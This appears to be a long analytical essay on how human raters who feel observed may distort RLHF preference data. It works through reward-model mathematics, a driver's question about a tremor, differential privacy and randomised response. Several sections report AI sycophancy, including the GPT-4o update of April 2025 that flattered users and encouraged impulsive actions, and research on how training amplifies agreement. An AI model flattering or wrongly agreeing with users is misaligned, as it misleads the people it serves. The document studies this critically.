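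The comparison isn't exact, because the participants were discussing politics with someone who had no power over their income. Raters might conform more to a reviewer who can affect their pay. Workplace research gives this concern some support. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising staff took part in a simulated meeting, and accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to over what was most accurate. Hall (2015) cites research linking accountability to flawed performance evaluations, which are also ratings that somebody else may check.

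Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. He said people benefit only when they answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Rating work could meet these conditions, but detailed guidelines, unknown reviewers and repeated items make that harder. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) calls for careful field trials before organisations rely on accountability to improve analysts' work, and such trials seem equally sensible for raters.

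### Should a model learn from private conduct or public judgement?

Even if a developer could measure exactly how observation changes ratings, it would still have to decide whether to use the observed ratings or the private ones. One view is that what people do in private shows what they want, while another is that judgements they would defend in public are more carefully considered.

The case for learning from private behavior is strongest when the user bears the consequences. Someone who reads an answer alone has no audience to impress, and a preference can be real even if the person is embarrassed by it. Almog's experiments support this view, because participants who expected someone to review their use of AI turned down good advice and did worse. A model trained on the choices people are comfortable making in front of others might serve those observers better than the users themselves.

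But people's behavior doesn't always show what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away. Kleinberg and colleagues model a user of an online media platform as two selves, an impulsive one that moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a thoughtful one that knows when it has had enough. They treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the user's real ones.

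Suppose the thoughtful self wants five items on average, and each is worth 2 points to it. Further items are worth nothing, and every item costs 1 point of time. If *p* is the chance that an item pulls the user straight on to the next one, the average session under these assumptions is:

*items viewed = 5 + p / (1 − p)*

When *p* is 0.5, the user views six items and gains 4 points. If the platform switches to more compelling content and *p* rises to 0.8, the user views nine items but gains only 1 point. At 0.9, the user would view 14 items in an average visit and lose 4 points, so the thoughtful self would stop visiting. If the platform's operators judged its content by session length, they would think it was improving until the user left.

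This model is about scrolling through media, whereas people usually open a chatbot with a purpose. But they can still reward an answer on impulse, for example because it flatters them. Privacy removes the pressure to please others but doesn't make people think more carefully.

Philosophers and economists have long debated whether to filter people's preferences before acting on them. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. He also thought that malicious and envious preferences shouldn't count in deciding what is best for everyone. The political philosopher Robert Goodin's essay "Laundering Preferences" argued that there can be good reasons to leave some preferences out of collective decisions, and that people do some of this filtering themselves when they take part in public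 life.

John Stuart Mill made a related case for open voting. He thought voters should have to answer for their votes because those votes affect other people. The same might apply to ratings that help train a model used by millions of people. But Mill accepted that secrecy was justified where powerful people, such as landlords or employers, could coerce voters. Paid raters whose income depends on a reviewer's approval are in a somewhat similar position.

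These arguments support public judgement less than they seem to. Harsanyi's filter depends on knowledge and careful reasoning, neither of which requires an audience. The judgement people defend in public also depends on the audience. In the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people took different positions depending on whether they expected to face a liberal or a conservative. A developer that trains on public judgement therefore has to decide which audience it means.

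Lambert cites research in development economics that distinguishes choice ("what do I want?") from preference ("is X better than Y?"). The driver mostly answers the first question when he clicks thumbs-up, while a paid rater comparing two answers to his message mostly answers the second. Some of the disagreement between users and raters may therefore come from answering different questions, and that part would remain even if nobody felt observed.

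### The driver's question as a test case

An AI system could answer the driver's question about his hand and his drinking in at least three ways. It could say that the cause is probably tiredness or too much coffee. It could tell him to see a doctor and say almost nothing else. Or it could explain that alcohol can contribute to a tremor, that a heavy drinker who stops suddenly can become seriously ill, and that a doctor should check for other causes.

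The driver, alone at night, might give the reassuring answer a thumbs-up because it lets him stop worrying. A paid rater might choose the answer that only refers him to a doctor, because a reviewer probably wouldn't object to it. The frank answer could lose both times, even if the driver would have been most grateful for it a month later. This case is invented, and real users and raters might choose differently, but it shows how both kinds of judgement could miss what would help him.

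Either the private or the public rating can be the better guide, depending on which answer the driver rewards in private. If he values the frank answer but would never admit to wanting it, his private rating is better, and a public one would push the model towards avoiding the subject. But if he rewards the coffee explanation every time, a rater who has to justify her choice to doctors with varying opinions might notice that it leaves out the drinking.

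The driver needs time to reflect without an audience he fears. If he could rate the answer privately after seeing a doctor, his rating would be more considered and less affected by embarrassment. Doctors could check the medical facts under their own names, since accountability to other experts may make them more careful. They would be less able to judge whether a frank tone would help him or make him close the app, so the developer would do better to ask people who have had the same problem about that.

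The driver's own preference should count for less if he asks whether he can drive the morning after drinking. He might privately prefer to hear that he'll be fine, but other people will be on the road.

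## From altered data to altered models

Training turns whichever ratings a developer trusts into scores that shape how the model behaves. The standard mathematics of RLHF gives an idea of how much the finished model could change if some raters avoid the frank answer about the driver's drinking because they feel observed. The examples below use invented ratings.

### How a reward model learns from choices

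Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that only the difference between two answers' scores, or rewards, determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. If *R(A)* and *R(B)* are the rewards of answers A and B, then:

*chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))*

The probability that answer A beats answer B is the logistic function of the reward difference, *R(A)* − *R(B)*. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer with a one-point lead wins about 73% of the time, and an answer with a two-point lead wins about 88%.

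In training, the developer has the choices and needs the rewards, so the calculation runs backwards. If a share *p* of raters prefer A, then:

*reward gap = ln(p / (1 − p))*

Now suppose people choose differently when they feel observed. Let *p₀* be the share who prefer A in private and *p₁* the share who prefer it under observation. If a fraction *f* of the ratings come from people who feel observed, the developer records:

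*recorded share = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × p₁*

The data show which answer won but not how the rater felt, so the reward model fits the difference between its scores for the two answers to this average. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the same formula for their hypothesis about raters under strain.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input. Its examples include who the rater is and which instructions she was following. A rater's belief about who will check her work also fits the definition.

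### Why more ratings don't remove a shared shift

Some of the error in a set of ratings is random, and it shrinks as the sample grows because errors in different directions increasingly cancel out. If 60% of all possible raters prefer the frank answer, the share in a sample of 100 ratings will typically be off by about five percentage points, and the share in a sample of 10,000 by about half a point.

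When observation shifts raters' answers in the same direction, collecting more ratings doesn't remove the shift. If observation lowers the percentage of raters who choose the frank answer from 60% to 45%, a sample of 10,000 will come out within about half a point of 45%. The larger sample makes the developer more certain of a figure that is 15 points below what raters would choose in private.

Careless clicking has a more limited effect. If one rater in ten picks at random, the more popular answer's recorded share falls from 60% to 59%, and collecting more ratings won't correct this. But random clicks only pull the share towards 50%, so on average they can't make the less popular answer win, whereas a shift shared by raters can.

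Raters who work under the same conditions may also make similar errors. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the ratings within each group. Their ratings are as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average less precise but doesn't push it in any particular direction. If raters all shift their ratings in the same direction, however, the average moves too, even if they never influence one another.

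### A worked example

Suppose raters compare two answers to the driver's question. The frank answer discusses his drinking, and the guarded one only tells him to see a doctor. In private, 60% of raters prefer the frank answer. Under observation, 45% do. The reward gap is then:

- in private, ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41
- under observation, ln(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20

When the developer trains the main model on these rewards, it subtracts a penalty for departing from the starting model. If training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, then:

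*final odds of the frank answer = starting odds × e^(reward gap / penalty weight)*

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, and the penalty weight is 0.1. With private ratings, the odds of the frank answer are about 58 to 1, so the finished model gives it about 98% of the time. With observed ratings, the odds are about 0.13 to 1, so the model gives it about 12% of the time. A 15-percentage-point shift among raters therefore shifts the model by about 86 points.

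In practice, only some of the raters may feel observed:

| Raters who feel observed | Recorded preference for the frank answer | Reward gap | Frank answers from the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| Half | 52.5% | 0.10 | 73% |
| Two thirds | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| All | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |

The average preference for frank answers falls below one half once more than two thirds of the raters feel observed. If the proportion who feel observed rises from 60% to 70%, the model's share of frank answers falls from 60% to 45%, whereas a rise from zero to 10% lowers it only from 98% to 97%. Observation therefore distorts the model's answers most on questions where raters are closely divided.

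### How the result depends on training

The penalty weight of 0.1 is as much an assumption as the ratings are. Other weights give very different results:

| Penalty weight | Frank answers after training on private ratings | Frank answers after training on observed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 12% |
| 0.05 | More than 99.9% | 2% |

With a penalty weight of 1 and equal starting odds, the model gives each answer as often as raters prefer it, so training passes on the observation effect without enlarging it. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider the case with no penalty, where a model that only maximises reward will always give the more popular answer, even if only 51% of people prefer it. They tested weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so 0.1 is a plausible choice. But a weight's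 effect depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the weight.

The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave the frank answer 90% of the time, training on the observed ratings with a weight of 0.1 would lower that to 55%, not 12%. If it gave the frank answer once in a thousand times, even training on the private ratings would raise that to only about 5%. Equal starting odds simplify the calculation but may be unusual. When Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of responses from two small language models, the starting model often strongly favoured one of the two, possibly because a model is less likely to produce a longer response word for word.

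The formula also assumes that training reaches the best possible trade-off, whereas real training usually stops earlier and combines several rewards. The calculation shows that a modest shift in ratings can cause a large shift in behaviour, but not that it usually does.

A third answer makes the result harder to predict. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the reward model will rank the answers by their average win rate against all the others. Suppose some raters also see an answer that blames the driver's tremor on coffee. Raters who feel observed become more likely to choose the guarded answer over the coffee one, because sending people to a doctor seems safer, but their other choices stay the same:

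| | In private | Under observation |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer frank to guarded | 55% | 55% |
| Prefer frank to coffee | 60% | 60% |
| Prefer guarded to coffee | 60% | 80% |
| Average win rate of the frank answer | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Average win rate of the guarded answer | 52.5% | 62.5% |

The guarded answer now gets the highest reward, although most raters still prefer the frank one when they compare the two directly. A developer who checked only that comparison would see no change.

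### Altered ratings and missing topics

In these examples, people rate answers to the driver's question but choose differently when they feel observed. Their altered ratings bias the reward for questions that are in the data. If the driver deletes the conversation or never asks his question, nobody rates the answers. When a topic is missing from the data, the reward model has to extrapolate from other questions, which may not work.

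Losing some conversations on a topic doesn't necessarily harm a reward model. The model scores answers to a particular question, so it doesn't need each topic to appear as often in the data as in real life. If a developer has 1,000 comparisons of answers about drinking and loses half of them at random, the expected reward gap stays the same, but the typical error in the recorded share grows from about 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points. Missing conversations affect usage statistics more, because those depend on how many conversations of each kind remain.

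Even losing a whole topic from the data can be harmless if people want the same things from answers on that topic as on others. Someone too embarrassed to ask about a rash probably wants a clear explanation and a list of warning signs, and a reward model can learn to score those highly from questions about headaches. The developer can also fill the gap by paying raters to write questions on the topic.

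Extrapolation is riskier when the missing detail changes what a good answer is. A reassuring answer about tiredness and coffee may be fine for most people who ask about a trembling hand, but it could mislead a heavy drinker. If heavy drinkers rarely mention alcohol, the reward model may learn from everyone else's ratings to give reassurance high scores, and do the same for the few who do mention drinking.

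Losing people from the training data can also cause trouble when their preferences differ from those of the people who remain. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Even though every rating is honest, training on their feedback produces a chatbot that mentions the grants less often, which makes the answers slightly better for most users and much worse for students who need the money.

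A question with a missing detail can also produce a misleading rating. Suppose the driver asks about his tremor without mentioning that he drinks, and gives a thumbs-up to an answer that happens to bring up alcohol. The developer records that someone with an ordinary question about tremors liked hearing about alcohol. If many people do this, the next model may raise the subject with everyone whose hands shake. That could be useful, but the developer can't tell from the data why people rated those answers highly.

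It is hard to test how well reward models extrapolate to topics people avoid, because the test would need honest ratings on those topics.

### Evidence that training amplifies what raters favour

The best evidence on how a bias in ratings could spread to a model's behaviour comes from research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse when RLHF makes this worse. When training pushes only gently towards higher rewards, the change in any behaviour is approximately:

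*change in how often the model does it ≈ covariance of the behaviour and the reward / penalty weight*

The covariance is positive if the starting model's answers tend to earn higher rewards when they show the behaviour than when they don't. It is close to zero if the starting model almost always or almost never behaves that way, because there are then few examples of the alternative to reward.

To test whether real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and either added a wrong suggestion from the user or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

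They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the selected answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

This is good evidence for the last step of the chain, from rewards to behaviour, but weaker evidence for the step from ratings to rewards, because the experiments started with finished reward models and didn't vary the human ratings behind them. A reward model could score a wrong answer above a correct one because raters liked agreement, or because it couldn't distinguish the two. The experiments also didn't vary whether raters felt observed.

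Shapira and colleagues rely on a proof to get from ratings to rewards. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices correctly, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers depends on the average of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) across pairs, where *p* is the share of raters who favour agreement, and not just on which side wins more often. Suppose 60% of raters favour agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% favour it in the tenth. The average is −0.09, so the reward model favours correction on average, even though agreement won in nine of the ten pairs.

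If a strict guideline makes paid raters almost unanimous on some comparisons, those comparisons could outweigh many others where raters leaned slightly the other way. A rule that every health answer must recommend a doctor might therefore affect the rewards more than the share of comparisons it applies to would suggest.

The researchers also suggest that raters might favour agreement because they find a supportive answer kinder or because they share the user's mistaken belief. They conjecture that models will become more sycophantic if the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. If they are right, replacing observed paid raters with ordinary users rating their own chats could reduce the bias caused by observation but increase the bias towards agreement.

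### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT became more sycophantic after OpenAI gave users' ratings a larger role in training one of its models, GPT-4o. The updated model, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its longer account in May, the company said users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

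OpenAI's tests before the release did not stop it. The company had tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the model. But a test based on thumbs ratings is unlikely to reveal a problem with training on thumbs ratings, because an answer that wins undeserved approval in training will probably win it in the test too. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and the company later said it should have paid closer attention to them.

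The thumbs ratings may have been only one of several causes, or not a cause at all. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and said in an early assessment that each change might have contributed. The company didn't publish a comparison with the same update without the thumbs reward.

The case also provides little evidence about the effects of observation. People may have rewarded flattery because they enjoyed it, without thinking about who might see their ratings. Feeling observed could even have helped, since users might hesitate to give outrageous praise a thumbs-up if they expected a reviewer to see the rating.

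### Socially desirable answers from language models

If observed raters reward respectable answers, models trained on their ratings should give respectable answers too. Several studies have found that models do, but these studies can't show that observing the raters is the reason.

In an early example, *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave language models a 100-item personality questionnaire. When they put 20 questions in each prompt instead of one, GPT-4's answers described someone more outgoing, conscientious, agreeable and open to experience, and less neurotic. Its scores shifted by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of people's scores. Telling the model that it was taking a personality test had a similar effect, even with one question at a time.

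The shift was larger in newer models. Going from one question to ten moved GPT-3.5's scores by 0.48 standard deviations and GPT-4's by 1.06. The researchers did not settle on a cause. Preference training might explain the difference, but newer models also differ in size and in their training text, which contains many personality tests and discussions of which results sound good.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine later models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model 50 invented characters to play and told it either to answer a questionnaire honestly or to make the best possible impression. With ordinary rating scales, all nine models gave more desirable answers on all five personality traits when told to impress than when told to answer honestly. When the models had to choose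 between two equally flattering statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts, one for each model and trait, remained statistically significant.

This shows that the models can produce socially desirable answers on request, and that a questionnaire's format can make it harder for them to do so. It's weak evidence about what their training rewarded, because it doesn't show how they answer when they aren't told to impress anyone.

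In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had three models play thousands of invented voters and answer US election survey questions on subjects such as refugees, gay marriage and health insurance. The models chose socially desirable answers more often than the real respondents did, though the researchers hadn't asked them to. The researchers suspect that this is largely because developers train models not to express harmful stereotypes. Political leaning is another possible cause, because whenever a question had a clearly desirable answer, that answer was also the more left-leaning one.

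*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after this kind of training, which none of those three studies did. It tested five pairs of models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each made up of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version that its developer had further trained to follow instructions. It also tested a sixth tuned model. The models and about 500 human participants per task judged the same short descriptions of people.

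In one task, a landlord had to decide whether to invite someone to view a flat. On a five-point scale, human participants rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who weren't trans. The largest Llama base model rated them 0.18 points lower, but its instruction-tuned version rated them 0.05 points higher. This suggests that later training made the answers more socially acceptable. But later training can't explain the preference in the Mistral pair, where the base model already rated trans women 0.17 points higher and the tuned version rated them 0.15 points higher.

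A separate test used questions that didn't contain enough information to answer, to see whether the models would fall back on stereotypes. Training reduced overall bias in both Qwen pairs, but the tuned versions of Mistral and the smaller Llama scored as more biased than their base models. However, the base models often gave no usable answer. Weeber and colleagues think explicit words such as "trans" trigger the socially desirable answers a model learned in training, while other stereotypes persist, but they acknowledge that they didn't prove this.

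Even where later training does change a model's answers, several parts of that training could be responsible. Developers instruct raters to prefer polite and fair answers, and raters may follow these guidelines sincerely. Safety training can penalise offensive answers regardless of what ordinary raters like. Fine-tuning on example answers also plays a part. Observation could influence some of these steps, but a model's answers could become just as respectable without it.

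Being observed may also have shaped the pretraining text. People wrote much of it for others to read, and people often present themselves favorably to an audience. A base model could therefore learn socially desirable language before anyone rates its answers. This is an inference from how people behave in public, and none of the studies measured it.

Neither the studies of models nor OpenAI's account isolates the effect of users or raters feeling observed. To do that, researchers would have to know which ratings people gave under observation and compare models that differed only in those ratings.

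### Feedback from AI systems and written principles

AI systems now make some of the comparisons in place of people, often by following a written list of principles. Anthropic published one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for these methods because, in their analysis, sycophancy comes from raters' preferences, so even a reward model that learned them perfectly would pass it on.

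An AI judge has no supervisor to please and no job to lose. But a developer may have trained it on human ratings, and in that case it can reproduce whatever observation did to them. In the worked example, suppose all the human raters feel observed and an AI judge now supplies a fifth of the comparisons. The result depends on what the judge learned:

| Source of the comparisons | Recorded preference for the frank answer | Frank answers from the finished model |
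|---|---|---|
| Observed raters only | 45% | 12% |
| One fifth from a judge that follows a principle of frankness and picks the frank answer 90% of the time | 54% | 83% |
| One fifth from a judge that learned from observed raters and always picks the guarded answer | 36% | 0.3% |

The second judge makes things worse because it removes disagreement. Of every 100 observed raters, 45 still chose the frank answer, but a judge that always picks the majority answer never chooses it.

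Different AI judges can also err in opposite directions. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small open models label posts from Twitter. Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive posts, while Mistral labelled 60% of the harmless posts in another set as hate speech. All three models understated opposition to abortion, labelling between 28% and 44% of the posts on the subject as opposed, compared with 67.5% in the dataset's own labels.

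Combining several judges might cancel the first kind of error, but not an error they all share, such as softening strong opinions. Checking only the totals can also mislead. Zephyr labelled 43% of posts as hate speech, which was the correct share, but it missed 32% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. These models labelled posts rather than comparing chatbot answers, and they are much smaller than the models a leading developer would probably use as judges.

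Written principles have an advantage over ratings because outsiders can read them and object. A developer that knows raters avoid the subject of alcohol can add a principle that health answers should discuss it frankly. But people also write principles with an audience in mind, particularly if the company plans to publish them. The principles may then favour what the company can comfortably defend, much as a paid rater favours an answer that no reviewer will question.

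Principles do not always have the intended effect either. When Kotte added instructions about safety, fairness and avoiding harm, Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion fell from 44% to 37%, further from the correct figure. Qwen's rose from 44% to 46%.

AI judges help even less with missing topics. They can compare any number of answers, but only to the questions they are given. If the developer takes those questions from users' conversations, they won't include the one the driver decided not to ask. The developer could have a model generate questions about drinking and trembling hands, but a model trained on guarded conversations may write guarded questions.

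## How the effect can be measured and reduced

A developer could estimate how often people hold back by telling different users different things about who will see their chats, then comparing what they type. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a deployed chatbot. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues came closest with their ten-student study of a privacy panel, which had no separate comparison group.

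### A randomised test of notices

Suppose a developer invites users to join a month-long study of how people use its chatbot, and randomly assigns those who agree to one of three groups. Everyone sees a notice above the text box that the company stores chats for 30 days, that software counts their topics, and that a person reads a chat only if a safety check flags it. The first group also learns that the company will do nothing else with their chats. The second learns that staff may also read chats to judge the quality of the answers, and the third learns that the company may train future models on the chats.

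The notices have to be true, so the developer must really keep quality reviewers away from the chats of people who have been promised this. Before the study starts, it publishes what it will measure:

| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Topics | Share of participants who ask at least once about a subject that outsiders rated as risky beforehand |
| Detail | Number of personal facts in each message on those subjects |
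| Ratings | Share of answers that participants rate, and their choices between prepared pairs of answers |
| Departures | Share who stop using the chatbot, delete chats or switch to temporary ones |

The prepared pairs are needed because people who feel observed may ask different questions. If they rated only the answers to their own questions, the developer couldn't tell whether the notice had changed which answers they prefer or what they ask about.

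Three groups allow three comparisons on each outcome, or twelve across four outcomes with one measure each. Even if the notices had no effect, twelve independent comparisons would have a 46% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. A developer that chose the outcome after seeing the results could report whichever one suited it.

The study would have to be large. If 2% of participants normally ask about their own legal trouble and a notice lowers that to 1.6%, the developer needs about 17,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A company with millions of users could easily run a study of this size, but a university would find it very hard.

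The developer should also count everyone it assigned to a group, including people who left. If the most worried participants leave, those who stay may write as freely as before, and an average over the remaining messages would show no effect. At the end of the experiment, the developer should ask participants who they thought could read their chats. A notice may fail to change behaviour because few people read it, just as few read the explanation of AI training that Treiman and colleagues offered.

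### Secret logging and consent

The ideal comparison group would be people who think nobody is recording them. But measuring what they type requires recording it, so the developer would have to lie to them. They would reveal things because of the lie, and a court could later demand the records. If the lie came out, users would have good reason to doubt every honest notice that followed.

A study that does not deceive participants about being observed cannot have an unobserved group, because if the company records nothing from a group, it has no data to compare. The study can therefore measure the difference between less observation and more, but not the whole effect of being observed.

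Asking for consent also changes who is in the study. Suppose 30% of users are wary, and that a notice about human review would cut sensitive questions by 40% among them and by 5% among everyone else. If both groups normally ask such questions at the same rate, the overall cut is 15.5%. But if only 20% of wary users agree to take part, compared with 60% of the others, wary users make up an eighth of the sample, and the measured cut will be about 9%. People who know they are in a study may also be guarded from the start, so a notice would change their behavior less.

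The invitation to take part could make people think about privacy. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues therefore did not tell participants that their study was about privacy, and left the subject out of the task descriptions. A developer could do the same and explain the purpose afterwards, as long as the invitation is honest about what data the developer will collect and people can withdraw their data once they know the purpose.

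### Randomised response

Randomised response, which Warner introduced in 1965, lets survey researchers ask about embarrassing things without learning any one person's true answer.

Suppose a researcher asks people whether they drink most nights. Each person first spins a pointer that only they can see. With probability 0.75 it tells them to answer truthfully, and otherwise it tells them to give the opposite answer. If *s* is the true share of people who drink most nights, then:

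*share who say yes = 0.75 × s + 0.25 × (1 − s) = 0.25 + 0.5 × s*

If 35% say yes, the true share who drink most nights is (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 20%. In a group of 100, 15 of those 20 people say yes, and so do 20 of the other 80.

More than half of the people who say yes therefore don't drink most nights. An employer who saw the driver's "yes" could raise his estimate of the chance that the driver drinks most nights from 20% to 43%, but couldn't be sure.

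The flips also make the result less precise. Höglinger and Jann, in *More is not always better*, give the general formula, which for this design is:

*variance of the estimate = variance of the recorded share / (0.75 − 0.25)²*

With 1,000 respondents, the typical error is 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points if everyone answered a direct question honestly. Matching that precision would take about 5.7 times as many people. The method may still be worth using if people lie when asked directly, because a direct question that produces 10% when the truth is 20% is off by 10 points however many people answer it.

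### Flipping preference labels

Software on a rater's phone could treat a preference label in the same way, sending the rater's real choice with probability 0.75 and the opposite choice otherwise. The developer would never learn which it had received.

This gives the rater local differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of what an observer sees, and "local" means that the randomness is added before the developer receives anything. The limit is a ratio, *e^ε*, and a smaller *ε* means more privacy. Here a rater who chose the frank answer is three times as likely to have a vote for it recorded as a rater who didn't (0.75 / 0.25), so *ε* is ln 3, or about 1.1.

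If 60% of raters prefer the frank answer, the developer will record 55%. A reward model that took this at face value would learn a reward gap of 0.20 instead of 0.41. But the developer knows the flip rate, so it can correct for it. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, provide a training formula that does this for a simple kind of reward model. They prove that the limit on its error grows, compared with training on unflipped labels, by a factor of:

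*(e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1)*

With *e^ε* equal to 3, the factor is 2. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the developer needs about four times as many labels to make up for the flips. The cost rises steeply as the flips become more frequent:

| Chance that the software sends the real choice | Growth in error | Labels needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times as many |
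| 75% | 2 times | 4 times as many |
| 60% | 5 times | 25 times as many |
| 55% | 10 times | 100 times as many |

Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that some extra cost is unavoidable for any method that hides the real labels from the developer.

These figures apply to protecting a single label. A person who rates many answers reveals more, because their labels can show a pattern even when some are flipped. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) analyses protecting everything a user contributes by dividing the privacy limit among their labels. If a user gives ten labels and *ε* is 1.1 for all of them together, the software can send each real choice only 53% of the time. The developer would then need about 330 times as many labels as without privacy. Paid raters make thousands of judgements, so protecting them this way is far too expensive.

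### What private training costs in practice, and whom it protects

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, measured how randomly flipping some preference labels affects a small open model. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. After ordinary training, the model ranked the answer people had preferred above the other one in 64.8% of test pairs. This fell to 60.3% when the researchers kept each label with a probability of 73% and flipped the rest. They didn't correct for the flips in training, so a method that did might lose less accuracy.

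The researchers' own method, PrivDPO, reached 63.6% at the same privacy level. It leaves the label unchanged and randomises how strongly each comparison pushes the model. Most of the time the push is in the right direction but somewhat too strong, and the rest of the time it is in the wrong direction. The sizes are chosen so that the average push is correct. The remaining gap of 1.2 points is close to the variation of about one point between repeated runs.

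However, PrivDPO needs the real labels. It protects raters from anyone who tries to work out their choices from the finished model, but not from the developer. A rater who picks the guarded answer because a supervisor might check her work would still have that reason under PrivDPO.

The same is true of the method Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) used in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*. They trained models to predict how groups of people answered the World Values Survey, an international survey about religion, politics and other personal subjects. Randomised response gave more accurate models than two other privacy methods at most privacy levels. But the researchers randomly flipped some labels only after many respondents' answers had been combined, so whoever combined the answers had already seen the real ones. They also found that accuracy approached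 that of ordinary training once *ε* was around 10, but hardly any labels are flipped at that level. At an *ε* of 9, they would expect to flip less than one of their 1,500 labels.

None of these methods hides the question. Jiang and colleagues assume that the text is public and only the choice is private, which suits a rater who compares summaries of Reddit posts. The driver's text is more sensitive than his choice of answer, because it reveals that he drinks most nights. A more general technique, which adds noise throughout training, can protect the text as well, but in Jiang and colleagues' test it reached only 55% accuracy, even at a much weaker privacy level.

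Random flips would also make it harder to check raters' work. A careful rater who gets 95% of the test items right would appear to get 72.5% right, and a careless one who gets 70% right would appear to get 60%. Halving the gap between them would help raters who fear unfair checks, but it would also make careless work harder for developers to find.

### What happened when researchers checked the answers

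Randomised response works only if people follow the instructions and believe in the protection. Höglinger and Jann tested this on 6,505 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants played a dice game for a $2 bonus and then answered a question about whether they had played honestly. In one version of the game, they predicted the roll of a die and then reported whether they had been right, so nobody could catch an individual cheating. By comparing the reported wins with the number expected by chance, the researchers estimated that about a quarter of the players had cheated.

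Only 10% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly. Two common forms of randomised response did not do detectably better. In another form, the crosswise model, people see the sensitive question next to a harmless one and say only whether their two answers are the same. Nearly 30% of the cheaters admitted cheating this way, but the method also classified about 11% of the honest players as cheaters, probably because some people couldn't or wouldn't follow the instructions.

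Higher figures for embarrassing behaviour are a poor test of the crosswise model, since false confessions raise them too. Earlier researchers had favoured the model because it produced higher figures.

In another version of the game, players could see that the researchers would know if they cheated. About 70% of those who cheated admitted it when asked directly, and the indirect methods seemed to do slightly worse. Höglinger and Jann suggest that the randomness may have made some people willing to tell a lie they wouldn't otherwise have risked.

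People who have done nothing wrong may also ignore the instructions in a randomized response survey. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments, which found that respondents worried an innocent answer would look like an admission. The technique sometimes produced lower estimates than direct questions did, and some estimates were negative. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was desirable or when the researchers described it as desirable.

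Even a few such people can spoil the result. If one person in ten says no whatever the pointer shows, the share who say yes falls from 35% to 31.5%, and the estimate falls from 20% to 13%. If nobody in the group drank most nights, the same behavior would produce an estimate of −5%.

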